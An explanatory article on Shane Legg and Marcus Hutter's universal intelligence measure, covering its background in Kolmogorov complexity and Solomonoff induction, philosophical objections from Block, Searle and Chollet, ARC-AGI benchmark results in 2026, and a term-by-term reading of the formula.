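# Universal intelligence and machine superintelligence in Shane Legg's work before DeepMind

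## Shane Legg's early work and the ideas it rests on

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed between 2005 and 2007. They proposed measuring a machine's intelligence by its expected reward across every environment that a computer program could describe, with simpler environments counting for more. The definition doesn't refer to brains, language or human test scores, so in principle it can place a dog, a chess program and a machine far cleverer than any person on the same scale. AI research had no agreed scale of that kind, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) Legg and Hutter complained that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", a problem they considered acute for systems very different from humans. The definition is also of historical interest because it was Legg's account of what a generally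 intelligent machine would have to be good at, written before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

### From New Zealand to Lugano

Legg, who comes from New Zealand, went to school in Rotorua and finished his undergraduate studies at Waikato University in 1996, according to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*. He then wrote a master's thesis titled "Solomonoff Induction" with Cristian Calude at the University of Auckland. The entry also dates the master's degree to 1996, but the bibliography of Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), dates the Auckland report of that title to 1997. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no real computer can carry out, became the foundation of his later work on intelligence.

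Before starting a doctorate, Legg worked as a software engineer, mostly for American companies specialising in AI, according to a speaker's biography in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). He worked for the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, among others. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", which became the field's name.

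In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel, who has a reputation as the term's inventor, credits Legg with suggesting it to him. He gave the same account in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adding that he had found the suggestion short on "pizazz" but better than any other he received. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the term in a 1997 article on future technologies, but Goertzel heard about the article only some years later. The term that spread came from Legg's suggestion and Goertzel's promotion of it. The evidence for Legg's part is Goertzel's two consistent accounts.

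In 2003 Legg returned to academia. He did his doctoral research at IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence near Lugano in Switzerland, on grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation, which he thanked for supporting "blue-sky research" that many funders would not touch. His supervisor was Hutter, who had already devised AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and the definition of intelligence grew out of that work. Its main publications came out over three years:

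- 2005: *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, by Legg and Hutter, a two-page conference abstract with the informal definition and a first short description of the measure.
- April 2006: *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, by Legg and Hutter, an eight-page paper that sets out the measure and its mathematics at greater length.
- 2007: "A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence", in which the pair gathered what Goertzel counts as more than seventy definitions from several branches of science and engineering.
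- December 2007: the long article *Universal Intelligence*, in the journal *Minds and Machines*.
- June 2008: Legg's thesis, which joins the definition to Hutter's theory and adds results on the limits of computable agents.

*New Scientist* covered the two-page abstract in August 2005, and a French magazine followed that autumn. Legg told Fievet (2005), in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, that the response had been "very positive" and that most of the criticism amounted to a belief that no formula could define intelligence. He defended his thesis on 17 June 2008, before a committee that included Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA, and afterwards won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

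### Agents, environments and what a computer can work out

Legg and Hutter's definition requires a way to describe any task, from playing a board game to landing an aeroplane. They took one from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent chooses an action, and its environment responds with information, called an observation, and a number, called a reward, that measures how well the agent is doing. This cycle then repeats.

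Their example is a game in which a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads in each round. A correct guess earns both 50-cent coins, and a wrong one earns nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0. With fair coins, one head turns up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so always guessing 1 earns 50 cents a round on average, against 25 cents for always guessing 0 or 2. If each coin instead lands heads with probability p, a guess of 2 wins with probability p² and a guess of 1 with probability 2p(1 − p), so 2 becomes the better guess once p passes two thirds. A player who does not know p has to learn it from the history of the game.

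The agent is a policy, π, that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the whole history. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so a person pushing buttons on a keyboard fits it as well as a program does.

The one large restriction Legg and Hutter put on environments is that they must be computable. Something is computable if a program could work it out, given unlimited time and memory. Most mathematical objects are not computable. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can arrange all programs in a numbered list. No such list can hold all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, so nearly all of those sequences have no program that prints them.

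An infinite sequence of fair coin flips is almost certain to have no program that generates it, but its probabilities are trivial to compute, since any particular run of n flips has probability 1/2ⁿ. The computability restriction applies only to the probabilities, so it still allows environments that behave randomly. Legg and Hutter add in their 2006 paper that nobody has ever shown a physical system to be outside the computable class.

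There are well-defined questions that no program can answer. The best known is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can answer it for every program. This result limits what anyone can do with the measure of simplicity on which the definition of intelligence depends.

### Kolmogorov complexity

A string of a trillion zeros would fill a hard disk, but a very short program can print it by looping a trillion times and outputting a zero each time. Most of what that program has to contain is the number one trillion, which takes 40 bits to write down. A trillion bits from coin flips have no pattern to exploit, so a program that prints them can hardly do better than contain the whole string.

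The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length, and U is the reference machine, in effect the programming language in which p is written. The trillion zeros have a tiny K. The coin flips almost certainly have an enormous one, because few strings have short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

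The digits of π look random, but a small program can generate them endlessly. Legg estimates that in C this program would be at least ten times as long as one that prints 1s forever, which is still very short.

No program can compute K. Running every program in order of length until one prints x doesn't work, because some programs run forever without printing anything, and the halting problem means there is no general way to tell these from programs that are merely slow. Other methods fail too. Suppose a program of a few thousand bits could compute K for any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This is a contradiction, because a program of a few thousand bits would have printed a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can produce.

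One can, however, approximate K(x) from above. The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x), and a longer search may find a shorter program, but one can never be sure of having found the shortest. In practice, researchers compress a file and use the compressed size as an estimate.

Since K counts bits in a particular language, a change of language will change its value. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Suppose p is the shortest program for x on machine U, and someone prefers a different machine, V. Because V is universal, there is some program q, an interpreter, that makes V behave like U. Feed V the interpreter followed by p, and it prints x. The complexity of x on V is therefore at most its complexity on U plus the length of q. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so

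|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x,

where c depends on the two machines and not on x. For a string with a complexity of a billion bits, an interpreter of some thousands of bits hardly matters. For a very short string it can matter more than anything in the string itself. Legg and Hutter write that the constant will be small "for reasonable universal Turing machines", meaning reasonable choices of reference machine, but nothing in the theorem picks out which machines are reasonable.

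### From Occam's razor to Solomonoff induction

What has program length to do with intelligence? Legg and Hutter make the connection with a question of the sort found in IQ tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10, because the kth number is 2k. But the formula

2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. There is no deep secret to it. The formula is 2k with an extra piece, 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4), which is zero for each of the first four numbers and 48 for the fifth. Multiply the extra piece by something else and the sequence will continue with any number one likes. The four observations cannot settle the matter, then, and whoever answers 10 has used another principle, Occam's razor: among explanations that fit the data, prefer the simplest. IQ tests mark 10 as correct. Legg and Hutter conclude that skill with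 the razor is part of what people mean by intelligence, even though definitions of intelligence seldom mention it.

Turning "prefer" into a number requires Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior (its probability beforehand) multiplied by the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Legg's thesis gives the example of a coin that might be fair, two-headed or two-tailed, each with a prior of one third. Four heads in a row rule out the two-tailed coin. A fair coin does this one time in sixteen and a two-headed coin does it every time, so the probabilities are now 1/17 for fair and 16/17 for two-headed, and the chance of another head is 33/34.

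Giving each option a prior of one third is less neutral than it seems, because the result depends on how one lists the options. If they are listed as "fair" and "not fair", the fair coin starts at one half instead. The approach fails with infinitely many hypotheses, because equal shares above zero would add up to more than 1. Statisticians have argued over the choice of prior for generations.

In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff found a single prior meant to serve for every problem. It gives each computable hypothesis h the weight 2^(−K(h)), so every extra bit in the hypothesis's shortest program halves its starting probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the program for "double k" takes 20 bits and the one for the long formula takes 60. The doubling rule then starts out 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as probable. Seeing 2, 4, 6, 8 doesn't change this ratio, since both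 rules predicted those numbers with certainty. If the fifth number is 58, the doubling rule's probability drops to zero, and the long formula becomes a serious candidate because its probability was never zero. Legg connects keeping such unlikely hypotheses with the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation consistent with the facts.

This weighting is the universal prior. Solomonoff also described it as the probability that a universal computer's output begins with a given string when coin flips determine its program. Coin flips produce a given short program more often than a given long one, so simple strings are more likely. The two versions agree to within a constant factor. Changing the reference machine also changes the weights by at most a constant factor, because it changes K by at most some constant c bits, and adding c bits to K divides a weight by 2ᶜ.

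Solomonoff induction means predicting with this prior and Bayes' rule. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe it as a combination of algorithmic information theory, the study of program lengths, with the Bayesian framework. To predict the next bit of a sequence, take every computable hypothesis, weight it by its prior and by how well it has done so far, and average the forecasts. In 1978 Solomonoff proved how good the result is. Suppose the bits really come from some computable distribution μ, unknown to the predictor. At each step, take the squared difference between the predicted probability of a 0 and the true one, and let S_t be its expected value at step t. Then

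S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

The sum covers infinitely many predictions but stays below a fixed number. If the true process has a complexity of 100 bits, the total is under 35, so the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is under 3,500.

The proof uses the fact that the true distribution μ is among the hypotheses in the average, with weight 2^(−K(μ)). The mixture therefore gives any string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its true probability. For any predictor, the total error up to a given step is at most half the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the data and the predicted one. Here that ratio is at most 2^(K(μ)), so its logarithm is at most K(μ) · ln 2, and half of that is the bound.

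Nobody can run the method, because its weights depend on K, which cannot be computed. Legg calls it "ideal, but unattainable", and values it as a standard for understanding methods that people use. For instance, if one treats all models as equally complex, it reduces to maximum a posteriori estimation, a textbook technique that picks the most probable model given the data.

Solomonoff's predictor is also limited to making predictions, however much computing power it has. That is enough for astronomy, where a forecast doesn't change the planets' orbits, but a chess player has to choose moves, and each move changes what happens next. In the late 1990s, Hutter addressed this problem by adding a theory of decisions to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which produced AIXI.

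## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments

Hutter designed AIXI to choose the best actions it can in any computable environment. Whether that amounts to intelligence depends on what the word means, and he and Legg started by collecting other people's answers. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, list 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. One of the 71 is their own:

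> "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Their later formula is a translation of this sentence into mathematics, so anything missing from the sentence is missing from the formula too.

### Where the sentence came from

Four of the psychologists' definitions are precursors of this one. W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". W. V. Bingham called it "the ability of an organism to solve new problems". David Wechsler, whose IQ tests became standard, wrote of a person's ability to "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". D. K. Simonton described a cluster of mental abilities that lead to "successful adaptation to a wide range of environments".

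Each of these definitions involves an individual dealing with something outside itself. Legg and Hutter called the individual the agent and what lies outside it the environment. Each definition also involves doing well at something, which implies a goal, though people's goals vary and the definitions mostly don't specify them. The emphasis on learning and new problems implies that the individual doesn't know in advance what it will face. Legg and Hutter expressed this as a "wide range of environments".

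Legg and Hutter's definition omits Bingham's restriction to organisms and any list of mental faculties. A statement signed by 52 experts, for instance, mentions reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Legg and Hutter don't dispute this list, but they regard the faculties as means to achieving goals. An agent without them would achieve fewer goals, so the definition already covers them, and a machine might succeed through faculties that no human has. They are more critical of Lewis Terman's definition, the "ability to carry on abstract thinking", because they think it only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking.

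In the long article, Legg and Hutter derive their definition from ten psychologists' definitions that they picked for having a similar perspective, and only then compare it with others, so it doesn't represent the whole collection evenly. If they had picked ten from the rest of the list, such as M. E. Haggerty's string of "sensation, perception, association, memory" and so on, their definition would have been about what goes on inside a mind. Many psychologists support their choice, but mainly those who think of intelligence as successful adaptation. Legg and Hutter admit that it's hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

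Legg and Hutter also dropped the word "learn" from their definition. Herbert Woodrow had defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and they use his phrase to ask whether a young child, who learns faster but can do less, is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that it depends on the time scale. Handling a hard problem at once reflects experience, and handling it after endless trial and error may take little intelligence, so the ability that matters is learning as fast as the problem allows. Under their definition, however, achieving goals counts toward intelligence whether or not the agent had to learn anything, and most objections to the definition start from this point.

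### Knowledge, chess, conversation and IQ

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, knowledge counts toward intelligence only if an agent can use it to achieve goals. They ask whether a library would be intelligent under the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon's 1921 definition, "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed".

Skill at a single task isn't enough to make a system intelligent. People once thought of fast arithmetic and a good memory for numbers as marks of intelligence, but both are trivial for a computer. They thought the same of chess until it turned out that a machine could play it largely by brute-force search. A chess program achieves its goal in one environment and fails in nearly all others, so it scores low on a scale that covers many environments.

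The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, measures how closely a machine resembles a human. Judges exchange typed messages with a person and a machine, and if they can't reliably tell which is which, the machine counts as intelligent. To pass, a machine has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. A very capable machine with no detailed model of human life would fail. People can fail too. Legg and Hutter recount a contest in which a judge took a human for a machine because the judge thought nobody could know so much about Shakespeare.

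IQ has a different drawback, which is that it ranks people against a population. A child's IQ was originally the age at which an average child performs equally well, divided by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Testers now fit scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100. With the usual American spread of 15 points, someone with an IQ of 130 outperforms about 98% of people, but the score doesn't measure by how much. If testers ranked machines against other machines, a program's score would fall every year as other machines improved, even if the program stayed the same. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted an absolute scale.

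IQ tests also rely on the assumption that the test taker isn't just a collection of tricks for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for humans but not for computers, because a program with separate routines for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies could earn a respectable IQ and be almost useless for anything else.

### Block's look-up table

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by what it does. The philosopher Ned Block had attacked that kind of approach in 1981 with an imaginary machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table. His argument runs roughly like this:

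1. A conversation of limited length can go only a finite number of ways, so a finite table could hold a sensible reply for every point in every one of them.
2. A machine that took its replies from the table would pass the Turing test every time.
3. Looking up replies takes no intelligence.
4. So a machine can behave intelligently without being intelligent, and behaviour alone can't establish intelligence.

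Nobody could build the table, because a judge typing 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 could produce 10³⁰⁰ different inputs, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the argument only requires that the machine be possible in principle.

Legg and Hutter accept that the same challenge applies to their own definition. They reply that an agent with a very high score can, by definition, solve a huge range of problems, and "we simply do not care" whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

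This grants the first two premises and does not address the third. A table of conversations is no help in landing an aeroplane, but a bigger table could cover both tasks. Legg and Hutter's formal measure caps the total reward from any environment and gives complex environments very little weight, so nearly all of the best possible agent's score comes from a finite number of environments over a finite number of steps. As long as there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, a finite table could copy that agent's moves over those steps and come arbitrarily close to the top score. Legg and Hutter therefore have to call such a table superintelligent.

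Legg and Hutter could avoid this by adding a condition about how the agent works. David Dowe proposed one for the Turing test: the machine must have a compressed representation of its subject, which a plain table lacks. R. R. Gudwin, another researcher in their survey, has a definition close to theirs but wants to examine a system's architecture as well as its behaviour. Legg and Hutter consider only behaviour. If the everyday concept of intelligence includes how an agent gets its results, their definition is closer to one of general competence. They would not mind much, because they argue that an agent with a high score would be powerful and useful whatever the measure is called.

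The objection is much weaker for machines that people can build. No real computer can store the table, so a computer that does well across very many environments must be exploiting patterns in them.

### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's argument, from 1980, applies to every computer program, however cleverly it works. Searle imagines being locked in a room with a rulebook, in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, he follows the rules, and the characters he passes out read like the answers of a fluent speaker. Turned against a definition of intelligence, the argument is:

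1. The person in the room does everything that a computer running a Chinese-speaking program would do.
2. The person doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.
4. Real intelligence requires understanding.
5. So a system can behave perfectly and still not be intelligent.

Dowe's condition doesn't help here, because the rulebook could be as compact and ingenious as one likes.

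Legg and Hutter reply to the Chinese room argument that if understanding makes no difference to what a system can do, it is of no practical concern whether the room as a whole understands anything, and they can't see how one would define understanding. If it does make a difference in some well-defined situation, they argue, the score already reflects it, because their definition of intelligence covers all such situations. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, and add that calling these things irrelevant to their aim doesn't mean denying that they exist.

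The reply rejects the fourth premise and doesn't address the other three. Someone who finds Searle convincing can still use the definition to compare what machines can do. But if understanding has no effect on performance, as in Searle's story, a high score is not evidence that anything in the machine understands Chinese, and Legg and Hutter don't claim that it is.

### Should intelligence include efficiency?

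Blockhead seems unintelligent partly because it is wasteful, and some researchers include efficiency in their definitions of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called intelligence "the ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". The AI researcher Pei Wang defined it as an information-processing system's ability to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources".

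Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to add limited resources to a definition of intelligence. If limited computing power is unavoidable, it constrains every agent and the definition need not mention it. They think Kurzweil's mention of limited resources may be harmless for this reason. If the limit is avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also point out that people don't normally measure intelligence by dividing ability by resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would consider it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

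The rat is a good argument against treating intelligence as a ratio of output to resources. It works less well against Wang's definition, which describes the conditions under which intelligence operates. Under that definition, a system with unlimited time and memory isn't exercising intelligence, because it can simply work through every possibility. This excludes AIXI, which has unlimited time and memory and is the most intelligent agent possible under Legg and Hutter's definition.

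Legg and Hutter come close to Wang's view when they discuss time. They say that solving a problem in the very long run, by trying vast numbers of solutions, might not take much intelligence. However, they apply this only to trials in the environment, which reduce the agent's reward. An agent that tests the same solutions internally before acting loses no reward, because their measure judges only behaviour. The dispute over resources is therefore the same as the dispute over Blockhead. For Legg and Hutter, a real program that needs a warehouse full of computers to match one person is as intelligent as that person. They treat "intelligence per unit of computational resources" as a separate goal for engineers.

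### Chollet's case for measuring learning

François Chollet, then at Google, was more concerned about knowledge and practice than about computing power. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) divides Legg and Hutter's definition into skill ("achieve goals") and generality ("in a wide range of environments"). The definition only implies the ability to learn something new, which Chollet wants to measure directly.

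One of his two main objections to the older view is that developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or giving it unlimited practice, without making it better at generalising. He describes a table that stores the right move for a dense sample of the situations in a video game and treats each new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough data, the table could master any video game, yet it would hardly generalise at all. It is a version of Blockhead small enough for people to build. His real-life example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2 play and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways of winning within days.

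Chollet's other objection is that no single scale fits all minds. Human intelligence is broad but specialised, just as human bodies can climb mountains and swim across lakes but can't survive on Venus. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet concludes that researchers have to specify the range of tasks a measure applies to, and that human tasks are the only range they can assess at present. He rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale by name.

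Chollet's alternative defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the test situations differ from those it practised on. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and get ten hours' practice at an unfamiliar game. By this definition, the one that then plays better is more intelligent. Chollet treats what a system has learned to do as a product of intelligence. When a neural network is trained to play a game, he locates the intelligence in the training process and calls the finished network a "skill program". He presents his definition as one that helps researchers make progress, not as the "one true" definition.

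Chollet objects that developers can give a system high skill at a task through built-in knowledge or extensive training, without making it more intelligent. The best reply for Legg and Hutter is that developers can do this only for tasks they know about. Their definition covers every computable environment, and the agent isn't told which one it is in. An agent that learns slowly also loses reward while it learns. Only something like Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up all its responses in a table, could have the answers for every environment stored in advance. Chollet's objection is therefore much stronger against benchmarks with published tasks than against the definition.

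Suppose two agents perform equally well, one because it started with the right knowledge and the other because it learned quickly. Legg and Hutter rank them as equals, while Chollet ranks the learner higher. He subtracts inborn knowledge from the result but not inborn strategies for learning, which he considers intelligence. He concedes that the line between the two is subjective, so his measure depends on a judgement that theirs doesn't need.

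Chollet argues against a universal scale by citing the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem weights all problems equally, but Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, so it doesn't apply to their measure. Chollet himself notes that the problems of our universe are not evenly distributed either. He also treats human specialisation as a reason to give up the universal scale. Legg and Hutter agree that humans are specialised, but they leave open whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, a question that experiments might answer.

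*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a middle position. It accepts quick learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chollet's definition is more useful for understanding how a machine will cope with a job that nobody prepared it for, while Legg and Hutter's is more useful for understanding what a finished machine can do, however it came by its abilities.

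### The ARC-AGI tests in late 2026

Chollet's paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose later versions are called ARC-AGI. A typical task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The tasks avoid language and learned symbols. They draw only on knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that psychologists think people have almost from birth.

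ARC-AGI-2 still uses grid puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that the best entry in its competition solved 24% of the private set in late 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a set of legal moves, and has to work out both the rules and the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the player's number of moves with that of people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

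The best verified score at launch was 0.51%. Scores then rose quickly, and much of the rise depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. ARC Prize now also reports results with a "provider adapter" that does both.

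| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The July figure comes from Zeng and colleagues and the December ones from Faisal. For September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and used them to plan. Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent explains the gap between the two columns. They define an agent as the whole rule that determines actions from history, so a model with a better memory is a different agent.

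These results show that machines can learn an unfamiliar game in as few moves as a person, but not that they are as intelligent as people in Chollet's sense, because the score counts only moves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls it an "opinionated decision" to use this one number to represent data, time, computing power and risk. The score leaves out the knowledge and practice that a model brings from its training, which Chollet insisted on taking into account. It also leaves out cost, which was about $19,000 for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on the earlier puzzles differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

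ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it. An agent has to achieve goals in environments it has never seen, and it does better the faster it learns. The main difference is that the designers chose the games to suit human minds.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a further doubt, that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. The competition scores on ARC-AGI-2 support this doubt somewhat, since ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built for the contest. The models in the table are general-purpose systems, so their scores are less open to it. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it doesn't treat the new scores as conclusive. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require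 inventing new ideas.

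## The universal intelligence formula, term by term

The sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments can't rank two machines until someone decides how to measure success in one environment, which environments to include and how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter made these decisions in their long article of 2007 and combined them in one formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

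Υ is the Greek capital letter upsilon, and Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The sum runs over a set of environments, E. For each environment μ in E, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward, and 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest program.

### Histories and the Two Coins Game

The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment goes first. It sends an observation o₁ and a reward r₁, the agent responds with an action a₁, and so on. The result is a history:

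o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

Each reward is a fraction between 0 and 1. π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent's second action is a₂ given the history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂, and μ(o₂r₂ | o₁r₁a₁) is the probability that the environment responds to the first action with observation o₂ and reward r₂. Since both probabilities depend on the whole history, an environment can reward something the agent did a million steps earlier, and an agent can use anything it has seen.

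Legg and Hutter illustrate the notation with their coin-guessing game, which they call the Two Coins Game. With fair coins, the environment's probabilities are:

| Guess | No heads | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4, reward 1 | 1/2, reward 0 | 1/4, reward 0 |
| 1 | 1/4, reward 0 | 1/2, reward 1 | 1/4, reward 0 |
| 2 | 1/4, reward 0 | 1/2, reward 0 | 1/4, reward 1 |

Anything not in the table, such as a reward for a wrong guess, has probability 0. The best agent for this environment always guesses one head, which can be written briefly as π(1 | any history) = 1.

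The probability of a whole history is the product of the environment's and the agent's probabilities at each step. The agent that always guesses 1 wins its first two rounds with probability 1 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4. Its expected total reward is the average of the total reward in each possible history, weighted by that history's probability.

### Early rewards against late ones

In the Two Coins Game, an agent that always guesses 1 earns twice as much per round as one that always guesses 0. But the game never ends, so both totals are infinite and can't be used to tell which agent is better.

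Comparing the agents' average reward per cycle would work here, but it ignores how long an agent takes to learn. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at cycle 640 and is ahead from then on. It would have the higher long-run average even if it had needed a billion cycles to find the better strategy.

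Reinforcement learning usually deals with this by geometric discounting, which multiplies the reward i steps ahead by γ^i, where γ (gamma) is a chosen number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten steps away and about 0.004 a hundred steps away. The discounted rewards always have a finite sum, and dividing it by the sum of the discounts gives a score between 0 and 1.

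The drawback of geometric discounting is its fixed horizon. The discounts 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95, so the entire future counts for as much as 20 steps at full value. Legg and Hutter say that such an agent won't plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, though this is approximate because 36% of the total weight lies beyond step 20. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* also measures the horizon as the number of steps that contain half of the weight, which is about 13.5 here. By either measure, the horizon stays the same however long the agent has been running. The explorer in the example beats its rival only if γ is above about 0.998, a horizon of about 600 steps.

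Legg and Hutter rejected geometric discounting for two reasons. First, the discount factor γ determines how far ahead an agent effectively plans, and whatever that horizon is, some tasks need a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Second, γ is a free parameter, so each value would give a different definition of intelligence, and they wanted a single one.

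Legg and Hutter also considered dividing the reward in cycle i by i². Under this scheme, the horizon grows with the agent's age: at cycle 1,000, about half the remaining weight lies in the next 1,000 cycles, and at cycle 1,000,000, about half lies in the next million. They found this appealing because people seldom plan more years ahead than they have already lived. However, they chose a rule they thought was simpler and more general.

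### A limit on total reward

The rule is that an environment's total reward can never exceed 1. Legg and Hutter call such environments reward-summable. The value of an agent in one of them is then the plain expected total, with no discounting:

V(π, μ) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … ≤ 1

The Two Coins Game breaks the rule, but one can fix it by giving a reward of 1/2 for a correct first guess, 1/4 for a correct second guess, 1/8 for a correct third guess and so on. A player can then win at most 1. Always guessing 1 has a value of 0.5, and always guessing 0 has a value of 0.25.

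Discounting had kept the sum of rewards finite and set the relative importance of early and late rewards. The limit on total reward now keeps the sum finite, and each environment sets its own balance between early and late rewards. One environment may give nearly all its reward in the first few steps, while another may give nothing for a million steps and then everything at once. An agent has to do well in both kinds to get a high score.

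This removes γ from the formula, but the choice of how to weigh near rewards against distant ones remains. An environment that gives reward only after n steps needs a program that specifies n. For a typical number around a million, this takes some 20 bits, which reduces the environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Distant rewards therefore tend to count for less, by an amount that depends on program lengths and therefore on the reference machine. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg and Hutter, acknowledges that tasks without an end have no unique best trade-off between short-term and long-term reward.

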